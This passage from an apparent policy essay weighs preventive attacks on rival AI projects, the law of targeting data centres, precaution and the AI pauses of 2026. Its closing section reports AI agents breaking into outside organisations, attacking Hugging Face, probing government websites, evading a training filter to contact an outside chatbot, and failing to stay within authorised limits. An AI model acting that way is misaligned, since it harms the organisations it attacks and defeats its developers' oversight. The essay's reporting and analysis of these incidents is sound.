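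Rehman and colleagues add that the threat of attack may make states race faster, and they warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". A state that reached superintelligence before being attacked could then prevent the attack, so each side would want to finish quickly and to strike its rival early. Hendrycks and Khoja again attribute this danger to the race and offer their stabilising measures as the remedy. Those measures might well help, but most of them, including inspections and agreed lines, require cooperation, and rivals could try them without threatening to attack each other. Hendrycks and Khoja think that wary governments would never accept such limits unless someone could enforce them.

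### How likely a preventive attack is

MAIM assumes that a state about to lose the race would attack. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examine how likely that is. Their framework concerns the political pressures on leaders, and it gives great weight to what leaders believe about AGI:

- how much economic and military power it will bring;
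- how quickly its effects will arrive;
- how long the first country to build it will stay ahead.

The danger of an attack is greater if leaders expect explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, and greatest if they also think the change will be sudden and the lead will last. Leaders who expect gradual effects that soon spread to other countries have much less reason to attack.

Burdette and Demelash work through three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. A second version of their study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, gives the same estimate. They also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one.

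This last finding is awkward for MAIM, which is mainly about a state that is behind threatening one that is ahead. One plausible reason for it is that the state that is behind would have to attack a stronger country over a danger that might not materialise. Another is that the state with the monopoly would know what AGI could do, would have AGI to help it attack, and might fear retaliation less. Once a state had that monopoly, it would be too late to threaten its project with sabotage.

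In *Heeding the Risks of Geopolitical Instability in a Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a typology of preventive responses that RAND published in 2025, Mueller considers what a state might do if its competitor seemed about to win the race, and what it might do if it had won and then faced a challenger. He thinks uncertainty about AGI could lead leaders to act because they imagine the worst, or to hold back because they won't take a great risk over a danger whose size and timing nobody knows.

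Mueller's essay for Kreps and colleagues sorts preventive actions by how extreme they are and how easily the victim can identify the attacker. Smaller attacks are usually easier to conceal, so the attacks that states find most tempting are also the hardest to deter by threatening retaliation, though they do less damage. He adds that China might not want to attack American projects. It could let American companies make the breakthroughs, then steal or copy the results and try to put them to better use.

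If beliefs about AGI matter this much, people who warn governments about it face a choice that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes as a trap in *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025). He asks whether it is better to explain to policymakers how powerful AI could become, or mostly to avoid the subject and hope that the technology itself brings stability. Clark thinks most people would choose to explain, but the study shows that explaining carries a risk.

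Mueller advises the country in the lead not to oversell the military potential of AGI, but recognises that governments have little control over this because companies and individuals have strong reasons to oversell it to investors. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Amodei and Altman on how AI could speed up AI research as evidence that governments should take recursion seriously. Claims that American companies make to attract investors can therefore become part of the Chinese government's threat assessment.

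Informed people disagree widely about how likely the threat is. Delaney thinks a country that built superintelligence alone would more likely than not gain a decisive strategic advantage. A reader who had investigated the same question replied that the chance was below 10 per cent. Two intelligence agencies with the same facts could disagree just as widely, and one of them might recommend an attack.

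### Attacks that nuclear powers decided against

The United States had the world's only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and some prominent people wanted it to use that advantage before it disappeared. Hendrycks and colleagues mention the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy.

American leaders had practical reasons for not attacking the Soviet Union first. They had only about 50 atomic bombs in mid-1948. NSC-68, a secret policy review completed in April 1950, judged that an atomic attack would not make the Soviet government surrender, and that Soviet forces could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. It added that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. That September the Air Force suspended the head of its war college, General Orvil Anderson, after he told a reporter that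 he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week if ordered to.

Poor intelligence would have made it hard to choose the moment. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviets tested their first atomic bomb, the Central Intelligence Agency still thought they would most probably get one in mid-1953.

President Eisenhower also rejected preventive war and doubted that winning one would gain anything. In 1954 he asked a group of officers what they would do after a victory that left the territory from the Elbe to Vladivostok in ruins and without a government.

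American officials later considered attacking China's nuclear programme. In July 1963 President Kennedy had his envoy Averell Harriman sound out Khrushchev on whether the Soviet Union would act against the programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. The following year Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, argued that a few Chinese bombs would not change the balance of power enough to justify the political damage and military risk of an attack. He also thought that even a successful raid might only delay the programme.

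On 15 September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than make an unprovoked attack. China tested one a month later. The bomb used uranium, although American analysts had expected plutonium, so a raid based on their estimates might have concentrated on the wrong plant. In 1969, during fighting on the Chinese border, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to a Soviet strike on China's nuclear sites. The official did not encourage the idea, and the Soviet Union did not carry out a strike.

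The governments in these cases doubted that an attack would end the programme, feared retaliation, and thought they could tolerate a nuclear-armed rival. China soon became less of an enemy to the United States than expected, and President Nixon visited Beijing in 1972. Attacks on nuclear programmes have targeted countries without nuclear weapons, such as Iraq, Syria and Iran.

Most of these reasons for caution apply to AI, and the risk of nuclear retaliation makes the case for caution stronger than in 1949 or 1964. Supporters of MAIM can reply that the governments held back because they could deter a rival with a few bombs, whereas a superintelligence might end deterrence. If that were true, the nuclear record would be a poor guide. Fearon doubts it, and leaders who share his doubts would probably hold back again.

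The United States did not attack to preserve its nuclear monopoly in the 1940s. This is also evidence against the finding that a state would do so, but it is weak, because the bombs of that time gave the country far less power than Burdette and Demelash ask their readers to imagine.

### Riding out the race

In nuclear planning, to ride out an attack means to absorb it and still be able to respond. Both superpowers put missiles in submarines and hardened silos for this purpose. A government that knew its forces would survive did not have to fire at the first warning.

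In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose something similar for AI. They want the United States to make its AI industry resilient, so that a rival would gain little by attacking it, and to develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled military capabilities, which may change quickly. The strategy is meant to avoid a disaster on the way to AGI, whoever is ahead, and to leave American leaders with as many options as possible afterwards, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

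Mazarr's proposal, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, involves more diplomacy. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would improve its intelligence about the other and keep investing enough to avoid falling far behind. Most importantly, the United States would prepare its whole society for AI-related attacks and accidents, through measures such as better cybersecurity and practice in running essential services when systems fail. He admits that the two governments trust each other too little for the promises to achieve much on their own.

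Unlike a threat, resilience works without anyone having to believe a promise about the future. But Mueller notes that a country pays for most protection in advance, whether or not anyone ever attacks, while a threat costs little until it is carried out. An attacker can also look for whatever the defender left unprotected. Private companies own most of the American AI industry, and they may resist spending money on duplicate facilities or accepting security rules that slow their work.

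Hendrycks and Khoja think that a heavily protected and secretive race would cause panic. Whether they are right depends largely on how AI develops. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others. If so, there would be no single moment when a rival had to strike or lose everything, and protecting the industry would remove much of the remaining temptation to attack. But if recursive self-improvement let one developer leap ahead, the same protection would shield that developer's project. A rival that could no longer interrupt the project with a limited attack might attack earlier or on a larger scale. Mazarr's view is a forecast, and he accepts that leaders who expected a sudden leap might act on that belief.

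Rideout also does less than MAIM to address loss of control. A country can prepare for an enemy's AI-enabled weapons much more easily than for a superintelligence that nobody controls. Spreading computing power across many protected sites might even make a runaway system harder for its own developers to shut down. MAIM at least targets the activity that its proponents consider most likely to produce such a system.

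Some measures would be useful under either strategy. Building data centres away from cities would save lives in any attack. Mueller singles out better attribution because it helps deter covert sabotage and threatens nobody. If a government's training run failed, better attribution would also help it tell an accident from an attack and avoid retaliating against the wrong country.

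## Do the criteria for anticipatory force fit dual-use AI?

A government that threatens to sabotage a rival's AI project needs to know when carrying out the threat would be justified. The usual criteria for anticipatory force come from disputes about armies, missiles and reactors. Three invented cases help to test whether they fit AI. In each, a government is considering an airstrike on the computers of a rival's AI project, or a cyberattack that would do similar damage.

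- **Case A.** A government trains AI at a secret site. Its leader has said publicly that AI will let the country dictate terms to every rival army, and a spy has found the site.
- **Case B.** A company trains a leading commercial model in data centres that also handle hospital records and bank payments. Its country's army could buy the model, as anyone else could.
- **Case C.** A research institute in a peaceful country is about to let an AI system design its own successors, in the hope of curing diseases. Its own safety staff think there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control.

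### Danger without mobilisation

An army has to move troops and fuel before it attacks, and other governments can often see this happening. An AI project gives no such warning, because a data centre looks much the same the day before a breakthrough as it did a year earlier. The project's capabilities may also jump suddenly. Suppose it has a 4 per cent chance each month of reaching some dangerous capability. It then has about a 62 per cent chance of getting there within two years, but the monthly chance never rises, so a government that waited for a sign that the breakthrough was close would never see one.

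Imminence is still a useful test, because reaching a capability is different from attacking. In case A, the government would still have to turn its model into a means of attack, choose targets and give the order. AI might shorten those steps, but they would take some time and could leave traces. Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, says that if the law allows anticipatory self-defence at all, the attack must be unavoidable and so close that there is no time for alternatives. Case A does not yet meet that standard, and case B falls much further short of it.

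In case C, if the safety staff are right about the danger, the experiment could cause harm directly, without anyone deciding to attack. Its start date is therefore a better sign of imminence than anything in case A. The International Court of Justice considered distant dangers in 1997, after Hungary abandoned a dam project on the Danube that it had agreed to build with Czechoslovakia. The court said that a peril could be imminent even if it was far off, provided it was certain and inevitable. Hungary lost the point because the environmental damage it feared was uncertain. A 10 per cent risk is also uncertain, and Hungary wanted only to get out of a treaty, which needs less justification than bombing.

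### Letting a machine make the forecast

If the problem is that people cannot predict attacks far ahead, better predictions might solve it. Grimal and Pollard (2023) argue in *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity* that future AI systems should be allowed to authorise self-defence against threats that are not imminent. They have in mind intelligent robots that can forecast an adversary's behaviour years ahead and act without human supervision.

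A state that expects an attack in 2029 can hardly show in 2021 that force is its last resort. Grimal and Pollard would have the machine apply that test to the situation in 2029 instead. If it has worked through every move and countermove, and finds that force will be the only option by then, the state may act now if acting sooner would do less harm. They call this "pre-emptive" self-defence, although by the usual definitions it is prevention. The machine would have to:

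1. confirm that the adversary is threatening serious and unlawful force, and will be able to use it;
2. establish that force would be a last resort at the future date;
3. choose only military targets, avoid excessive civilian harm, and consider how people would rebuild afterwards.

Existing law does not require a state to consider rebuilding, so in that respect the test is stricter.

Grimal and Pollard test their criteria on an imaginary island, Europa. Its nuclear-armed rival, Hegemone, has been building up its forces for 15 years, has launched cyberattacks on Europa's military bases and is now massing troops on a nearby island. They accept that Europa probably could not use force under current law. If a machine could detect when an attack had become inevitable, they would let Europa act, mainly through propaganda intended to make other people use force against Hegemone. They only briefly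 raise the possibility of a direct attack by Europa, and they leave it open.

Their best argument is that the present rule can permit force too late. Once nuclear missiles are in the air, there may be nothing left to defend, and a lawful response would be little more than revenge. Roscini adds that AI might be less prone than human leaders to emotion and misjudgement.

But nobody has come close to the accuracy the proposal assumes. Grimal and Pollard compare their machine to a chess engine, but admit that chess has few pieces and fixed rules. Roscini mentions software that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, and suggests a similar system could predict whether a state will repeat an attack. Designers of court software can check it against the later conduct of thousands of defendants, but there have been far too few wars between great powers to test a machine that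 predicts them.

Roscini also doubts that programmers could turn the legal tests into code. Whether an alternative to force was reasonably available depends on context, and proportionality requires someone to weigh different values against each other. He finds no basis for preventive self-defence in Article 51 or in state practice, and more accurate forecasts would not create one. Kgomosotho (2025), in *New and Emerging Terminologies in Ethical AI Principles*, points out that governments are still deeply divided over terms such as "expanded imminence", which some of them introduced after the September 2001 attacks. He insists that new vocabulary cannot change states' obligations to each other without their agreement.

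The symmetry objection also applies. Grimal and Pollard recognise that if both sides had such machines, the machines might try to bluff each other, perhaps too fast for people to supervise. Each machine would also have to predict whether the other was about to recommend a preventive attack.

A deeper problem with their argument is that a machine that could foresee every move until 2029 should also be able to find a way to avoid the war. The better its forecasts, the harder it is to believe that force is the only option. An imperfect machine could still provide useful evidence in case A, where the question is what a government will do. It would help much less in case C, where nobody is planning an attack.

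### What a training run shows about intent

Walzer's test requires a manifest intent to injure and active preparation to do so. Training an AI model is poor evidence of either. A single training run can produce a model that writes software, designs drugs and finds weaknesses in an air-defence network, so even a spy inside the data centre might not learn how the developer intended to use it. Secrecy doesn't prove hostile intent, since companies also hide their work from thieves.

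The evidence of intent therefore has to come from elsewhere. In case A, the leader's speech is weak evidence, because Walzer does not count boasts as threats and politicians often promise dominance to impress voters or investors. Orders telling the armed forces how to use the finished model against a particular country would be much stronger evidence. Case B has no such evidence, and case C fails this part of the test completely.

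Training a general model is more like building a steelworks than massing tanks on a border, because it gives a state the means to do many things, including making weapons. Preparation for an attack would include adapting the model to a rival's networks, planting backdoors in them, or connecting the model to weapons. Someone who believes that the finished model could disarm a rival within hours has a reason to count the last training run as preparation too. But they need evidence that the model could do this, and the leader's ambition isn't evidence of that.

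### Is seeking dominance an act of aggression?

Some defenders of MAIM would say that case A needs no further preparation, because the bid for dominance is already an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state could treat the pursuit of dominance through superintelligence as an act of war. Rehman and colleagues at RAND had called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", and Hendrycks and Khoja reply that those words better describe the bid for dominance. In their view, a rival that threatens sabotage is defending itself and trying to keep some balance of power.

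The law supports the critics. The UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression requires the use of armed force, which training a model does not involve. In its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice said that no rule limits a state's armaments unless the state has accepted one. But the court said in 1996 that a threat of force is illegal under Article 2(4) if carrying it out would be illegal. Threatening to bomb the site in case A would therefore be unlawful unless bombing it would be lawful self-defence. Minor cyber sabotage may not count as force, but it could still violate the other state's sovereignty.

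The moral question is harder. A threat is usually coercive if it would leave its target worse off than the target is entitled to be. By this standard, a householder who threatens to call the police on a burglar does not coerce him, because the burglar has no right to carry on. Whether MAIM is coercive depends on whether the project already wrongs other countries. In case A it may, since on McMahan's account, people can become liable to defensive harm by planning unjust violence. But the leader would have to be planning to subjugate others, not merely to become stronger than they are. Walzer rejects wars fought to preserve a balance of power.

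Hendrycks and Khoja's claim would also apply to their own country. The White House's *AI Action Plan* describes a race for "global dominance", and they quote Amodei's remark that a temporary lead in AI could become a lasting advantage. A Chinese planner who accepted their argument could cite both as evidence of American aggression. Hendrycks and Khoja would presumably answer that only a serious attempt at superintelligence counts, and that the plan is mostly about markets. But they also say that states will sabotage projects they *perceive* as imminent threats, so the most fearful state would decide when to act. Their argument is persuasive when there is good evidence of a project like case A, but it gives no reason to attack the company in case B.

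### What a strike would achieve

Even a government with a just cause has to show that force is necessary and has a reasonable prospect of success. Just-war theorists apply the second condition because it is wrong to kill people for nothing. *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom* (Renic, 2026) examines that condition when leaders use AI to help them decide on force. The condition is also hard to satisfy when AI is the target.

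A trained model is easier to replace than a reactor because it is a file that can be copied. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Suppose an attacker has an 80 per cent chance of destroying the site in case A, and there is a 60 per cent chance that nobody has kept a copy elsewhere. The attack then has only a 48 per cent chance of eliminating the model, and even if it succeeds, the people who built the model will still know how they did it.

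An attacker therefore has the best chance of success before training finishes, when evidence of the model's capabilities is weakest. Waiting improves the evidence but gives the owner time to copy the model. Israel faced a less severe version of this choice at Osirak, where it wanted to bomb the reactor before it was running.

Destroying the computers would still have some effect in case A, because a government with a hidden copy needs chips to run it on a large scale. In case B the company probably has other data centres and certainly has competitors, so an attacker would have to hit much of the industry to make a lasting difference. In case C a strike might delay the experiment until somebody else tried it. The delay would be valuable if governments used it to agree on safeguards, but a country that had just been bombed might be unwilling to negotiate.

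The milder measures available also differ between the cases. In case A, better defences and deterrence might protect a rival against the state. In case B, a government could restrict sales to the army or stop buying from the company. In case C, the institute does not want a disaster, so showing it the evidence and offering to help with safety might be enough. That is a reason to try persuasion much harder in case C than in case A, even though the danger may be closer in case C.

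### Data centres as military targets

Most of the older debate about digital targets concerned hacking, according to Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026). That changed in March 2026, when Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during the war with the United States and Israel. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, calls this the first documented case of a military deliberately targeting commercial data centres. Amazon reported structural damage, power loss and water damage from firefighting, according to The Intercept (2026). People in the Emirates lost access to banking and food-delivery apps. SMEX, a digital rights group, cites reports that American and Israeli forces struck at least two data centres in Tehran, one reportedly linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

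Article 52 of Additional Protocol I defines a lawful target. Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined the protocol, but the same definition binds them as customary law. CCDCOE, a cyber defence centre linked to NATO, sets out the definition's two conditions in *Military objectives*. An object must "make an effective contribution to military action" by its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying or disabling it must also offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time.

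An object that does not meet both conditions is a civilian object. Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* stresses that the law has no intermediate category for dual-use objects. A data centre that serves both an army and a hospital can be a military objective. It may qualify even before the army starts using it, because "purpose" covers intended future use.

Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* applies the rule to individual buildings. A data center must be serving the military or be about to, so a contract between its owner and an army isn't enough. Having once been used to train a military model isn't enough either, unless the building still runs, updates or stores something useful to the armed forces, or there is a plan for it to do so. If there is doubt, the prevailing view is that the attacker must treat the building as civilian. Iranian state television said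 the strikes were meant "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy, but an attacker has to establish that role before striking.

Under these rules, the site in case A would probably be a military objective during a war. The company's data centres in case B would not be, unless the army was using them or had firm plans to. It is only speculation that an army could buy the model. The institute in case C is civilian however dangerous its work is, because Article 52 concerns contributions to military action. The protocol gives special protection to dams and nuclear power stations because attacking them could release the danger they contain. Bombing a data centre would not release such a danger, but the protection shows that a facility does not become a lawful target just by being hazardous.

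Suppose the army in case B does start using the company's servers. Lawyers then disagree about the hospitals and banks:

| | United States and Israel | International Committee of the Red Cross |
|---|---|---|
| **Civilian servers in the same building** | Part of the target, so damage to them doesn't count | Civilian, so damage to them counts against the attack |
| **Patients who die because records are lost** | Count, if the attacker could foresee it | Count, if the attacker could foresee it |
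| **Customers who cannot reach their accounts** | Mere inconvenience does not count | Mere inconvenience does not count |

Foreseeable deaths count on either view, so the disagreement matters less for hospitals than it first appears to. In practice, though, an attacker may not know which hospitals depend on the building. The strike also achieves less if the military data is copied elsewhere, which Just Security considers relevant to whether the civilian harm is excessive. A cyberattack that disabled only the military servers would be better where feasible, and the Red Cross view would require the attacker to consider it.

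The army, too, must take feasible precautions to protect civilians, for instance by keeping its data off servers that hospitals need. South Korea built a separate data centre for defence, and Amazon sells the Pentagon portable ones. UNIDIR adds that cloud companies spread their work across borders, so the computers an attacker wants to disable may be in a neutral country.

A first strike that satisfied Article 52 would still be unlawful unless the attacker had a right to use force and its whole operation was proportionate to the aim of self-defence. Roscini says that a state acting against an imminent attack needs a reasonable expectation of what that attack would do, based on more than speculation. Nobody can yet form such an expectation about an attack by a superintelligence. The International Court of Justice has declined to rule out even nuclear weapons when a state's survival is at stake,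 so a government that believed the worst about case A could claim very wide permission to use force.

### When nobody intends any harm

Case C resembles a puzzle that Robert Nozick posed in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Someone throws an innocent man down a well at you, and the man will crush you unless you destroy him with a ray gun as he falls. Most people think you may shoot. Judith Jarvis Thomson defended this in 1991 by arguing that the man will otherwise violate your right not to be killed, even though he has done nothing wrong. Michael Otsuka replied in 1994 that the falling man is no more responsible for the danger than a bystander, and that you may not kill a bystander to save yourself.

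The directors of the institute are easier to judge than the falling man, because they chose to run the experiment and know the risk. They are closer to the careful driver whom McMahan considers liable to defensive harm when the car goes out of control. Their case is arguably worse, since a 10 per cent chance of disaster is far higher than the risk of an ordinary drive. The night guard and the people living next door have not imposed the risk on anyone, so an attacker would have to justify harming them as it would any other bystanders. An attack that destroyed computers in an empty building would avoid most of this problem.

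The institute could wrong people by exposing them to the risk of a disaster, even if the disaster never happens. Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher, argues that imposing a risk is acceptable when it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the people exposed. Air travel is roughly like this, because people on the ground accept a tiny risk from aircraft and can fly too. The institute could argue that everyone would benefit from its cures, but other countries would still have good reason to object, because the risk is much larger than the risk from aircraft and they would have had no say in it.

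A state's right to object to a hazard in another state does not imply a right to use force against it. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter that had damaged land in the American state of Washington. Canada had to pay compensation and the smelter had to accept controls. The best precedent for force is the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967. British aircraft bombed the wreck, which lay outside British waters, to burn the oil before it reached the coast, and other governments did not protest. But bombing an abandoned wreck is different from bombing a working laboratory on another state's territory. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, later cited the incident as an example of necessity, but said that necessity cannot excuse breaking the ban on aggressive force.

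Human extinction would be worse than an oil spill, so even a small risk of it is worth investigating, but an attacker still needs good evidence that the risk is real and that a strike would reduce it. Supporters of a strike might argue that a 1 per cent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, far more than any raid would cause. But a chance of one in 100,000 still amounts to 80,000 expected deaths, so if this arithmetic were enough, it would justify bombing almost any laboratory that somebody credible feared.

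Hendrycks and Khoja say that even a state's allies would have reason to fear a recursion, because they too could suffer if it escaped control. That is true, but if the government planning the attack is running similar experiments at home, it is imposing the same kind of risk on the institute's country and can remove part of the danger by stopping them.

### Force authorised by treaty

Many objections to preventive force concern a state acting on its own judgement. Setting the rules beforehand in a treaty might address them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a worldwide halt to large training runs in *Time* magazine in March 2023. He wanted limits on computing power that would apply to governments and armies as well as companies. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of chips, he wrote, governments should "be willing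 to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He accepted that this could carry some risk of nuclear war.

He was describing enforcement by states, though some readers misread this as a call for vigilante violence. But the country he wanted to bomb had not signed any agreement. A treaty binds only the states that join it, so an attack on an outsider is still preventive, however many governments support it.

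MIRI's draft *International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would allow "protective actions" against anyone developing superintelligence, including countries outside the agreement. These could range from cyber sabotage to military attacks on AI hardware. Members would normally try sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council first. Any force would have to be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker would have to state publicly what would make it stop. Other members would agree not to treat such force as aggression.

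For members, this answers several objections. They would know where the line was and would have accepted the same risk of attack as the other members. A member would also find it harder to claim that a strike on its illegal data centre was the start of a conquest. The draft is weaker on collective authority, because a single member could decide that the evidence was credible and act on it. The danger is clear from the 1960 treaty guaranteeing Cyprus's independence, which allowed Britain, Greece and Turkey each to act to restore the settlement. Turkey relied on the treaty when it invaded in 1974, and its troops are still there. The African Union's founding treaty is safer in this respect, because the Union can intervene in a member state over genocide and similar crimes only if its assembly decides to.

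For outsiders, the draft appeals to the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which brings back the problem of imminence. The treaty's members could improve the evidence by checking each other's intelligence, much as Buchanan and Keohane proposed, but they could not give themselves a legal right that none of them had separately, because the Charter prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it.

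The Security Council can authorise force without an imminent attack if it finds a threat to the peace. Grimal and Pollard describe how broadly it has interpreted that phrase since the 1990s. The Council has applied it to Libya's refusal to hand over the suspects in the Lockerbie bombing and to the overthrow of Haiti's government. It could reasonably apply it to an experiment that endangered everyone. But any permanent member, including the United States and China, can veto a resolution, so the Council could authorise force only against a country that no permanent member wants to protect. That might be true of the country where the institute in case C is based, but probably not of the powerful state in case A.

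Prior consent and a collective decision would therefore most strongly support using force against a member that broke its promise. But they would not protect the hospitals in case B, correct a mistaken estimate in case C, or stop a nuclear-armed member from firing back.

| Criterion | A: secret bid for dominance | B: commercial developer | C: risk of losing control |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Imminence** | Not met until the state commits itself to an attack | Not met | Arguable once the experiment is about to begin, but the harm is uncertain |
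| **Intent** | Declared, though a speech is weak evidence | No sign of hostility | None |
| **Preparation** | Planning and equipping an attack would count; training alone probably would not | Ordinary business | The experiment is itself the dangerous act |
| **Necessity** | Defence and deterrence may be enough | Controls on military sales may be enough | Persuasion and technical help may be enough |
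| **Prospect of success** | Best before training ends, when evidence is weakest | Poor, with many sites and competitors | Probably only a delay |
| **Discrimination** | Site probably a lawful target in wartime | Civilian unless the army uses it or plans to | Civilian, however dangerous |
| **Proportionality** | Possible with strong evidence of a threat to survival | Very hard to meet if hospitals depend on the site | Possible if the risk is well supported and few people are in danger |
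| **Authority** | A great power would veto UN action | No basis for UN action without a wider threat | Security Council, or a treaty the country has joined |

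## Pauses, precaution and agreements made before harm occurs

A government that fears a dangerous AI experiment can start by restricting its own laboratories, which does not require it to justify an attack on anyone. Defenders of such restraint often appeal to the precautionary principle, which environmental lawyers developed for dangers that might become irreversible before anyone could prove them.

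### The precautionary principle

Under the weak form of the precautionary principle, uncertainty is no excuse for doing nothing. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference in 1992, states that when there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". A developer could satisfy this version by adding monitoring and continuing its work.

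The strong form of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a risky activity. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and environmental campaigners issued in 1998, takes this position. Under it, a developer could not train a more capable system without first showing that it would be safe. Nobody knows how to show this for an AI that could design its own successors, so the strong form would amount to a ban for now.

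The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every option, because inaction has risks too. Keeping a new drug off the market protects patients from its side effects but leaves some patients untreated. In an AI race, a careful developer that stops may let a careless one finish first. Precaution can even support preventive war. In 2002, President George W. Bush defended striking early by saying, "If we wait for threats to fully materialize, we will have waited too long."

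In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a narrower principle, that people should choose the option with the least bad worst outcome only if they have no reliable probabilities, care little about what they might gain by taking the risk, and face an unacceptable outcome under the other options. Advanced AI meets the first condition. It less clearly meets the second, since many people care a great deal about the cures it might bring. If a rival might lose control of its own system during a pause, then pausing could also end in catastrophe, and the third condition would give little reason to prefer it.

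It is therefore necessary to compare the risks of stopping and continuing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leading developer has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster if it continues. A pause would let it reduce that to 2 per cent, but a careless rival with a 10 per cent chance might overtake it. If the chance of being overtaken is p, the overall risk after a pause is

2(1 − p) + 10p = 2 + 8p per cent.

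Pausing is safer if p is below 37.5 per cent. A developer with a seven-month lead could stop for two weeks with little danger of losing it, though two weeks may be too short to make its system much safer. A two-year pause would probably not meet this condition unless the rival stopped too.

### What restraint assumes about the rival

| Type of restraint | What the developer or government does | What it assumes about the rival |
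|---|---|---|
| **Unilateral** | Holds back whatever others do | The rival will not overtake it in that time, or its doing so would be less dangerous than continuing |
| **Conditional** | Holds back as long as others do | The rival prefers mutual restraint to winning, and each can see what the other is doing |
| **Verified agreement** | Holds back under shared rules that inspectors check | The rival might cheat, but inspectors would notice in time to respond |

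Unilateral restraint can begin immediately because it requires no negotiations. The competitor clauses in Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety policies make restraint partly conditional on what competitors do. Conditional restraint works best in an assurance game, where each side prefers to hold back if the other does, but it can collapse if neither side can see what the other is preparing.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 while they negotiated a ban, but they had not agreed on any inspections. On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing after preparing in secret, and the United States followed two weeks later.

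The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which is still in force, banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance. It left out underground tests because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many inspections to allow, and both went on testing underground for decades.

### The pauses of 2026

AI developers held back some of their work several times in 2026. These were unilateral decisions, and most of them followed an incident.

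OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, Axios reported. The paused training, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, prepares OpenAI's latest models for release. The announcement came a month after OpenAI discovered that its agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after that run restarted.

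Anthropic had a similar problem. It disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, it said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments (the simulated settings in which models practise tasks) for several weeks.

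OpenAI stopped more of its work in September. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent had got round an internet filter during training and put questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. It then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and operation of its most capable models that involved tool use, a term it defined broadly. The Associated Press linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

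Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. Cancelling a release protects the public from misuse of the model, but the developer can still run it internally. Internal use can also cause harm, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

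These decisions count against the claim that competition makes any pause impossible, since OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped valuable work without waiting for anyone else. But they had strong selfish reasons to stop, because a company whose agents break into other people's computers can expect lawsuits and investigations. Most of the pauses were also short, and each company decided for itself when it was safe to continue. The pauses are therefore weak evidence that a developer would stop for a year over a danger that had not yet caused an incident.

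### Amodei's case for a slower frontier

Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He wrote that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry, and he proposed three steps:

1. Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies.
2. The industry would coordinate how fast it advances.
3. Governments would cooperate globally.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Sam Altman agreed with the essay and said OpenAI would match that commitment, while Elon Musk, who runs a competing developer, posted "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. A 2026 open letter was also titled *Pacing the Frontier*.

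The first step could make conditional restraint easier, because an evaluator inside a company can see work that the company's competitors cannot. It would help only if the evaluators could report publicly, or to someone with the power to act. The second step would probably require the government's permission, because American courts may treat an agreement among competitors to delay their products as a cartel, even if the motive is safety.

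Amodei wants to slow down and keep the American lead over China, which is why he also supports tighter chip controls. The two aims are compatible if developers can use the lead to work on safety. With a lead of seven months, they could take three months longer and still be four months ahead. Tighter controls might give them more time.

This plan is harder to reconcile with his third step. China would be agreeing to limits that kept it behind while the United States restricted its access to chips. It might accept if it feared loss of control enough, but it would probably want something in return, such as looser restrictions. Each such concession would reduce the lead that makes slowing down seem safe to Americans.

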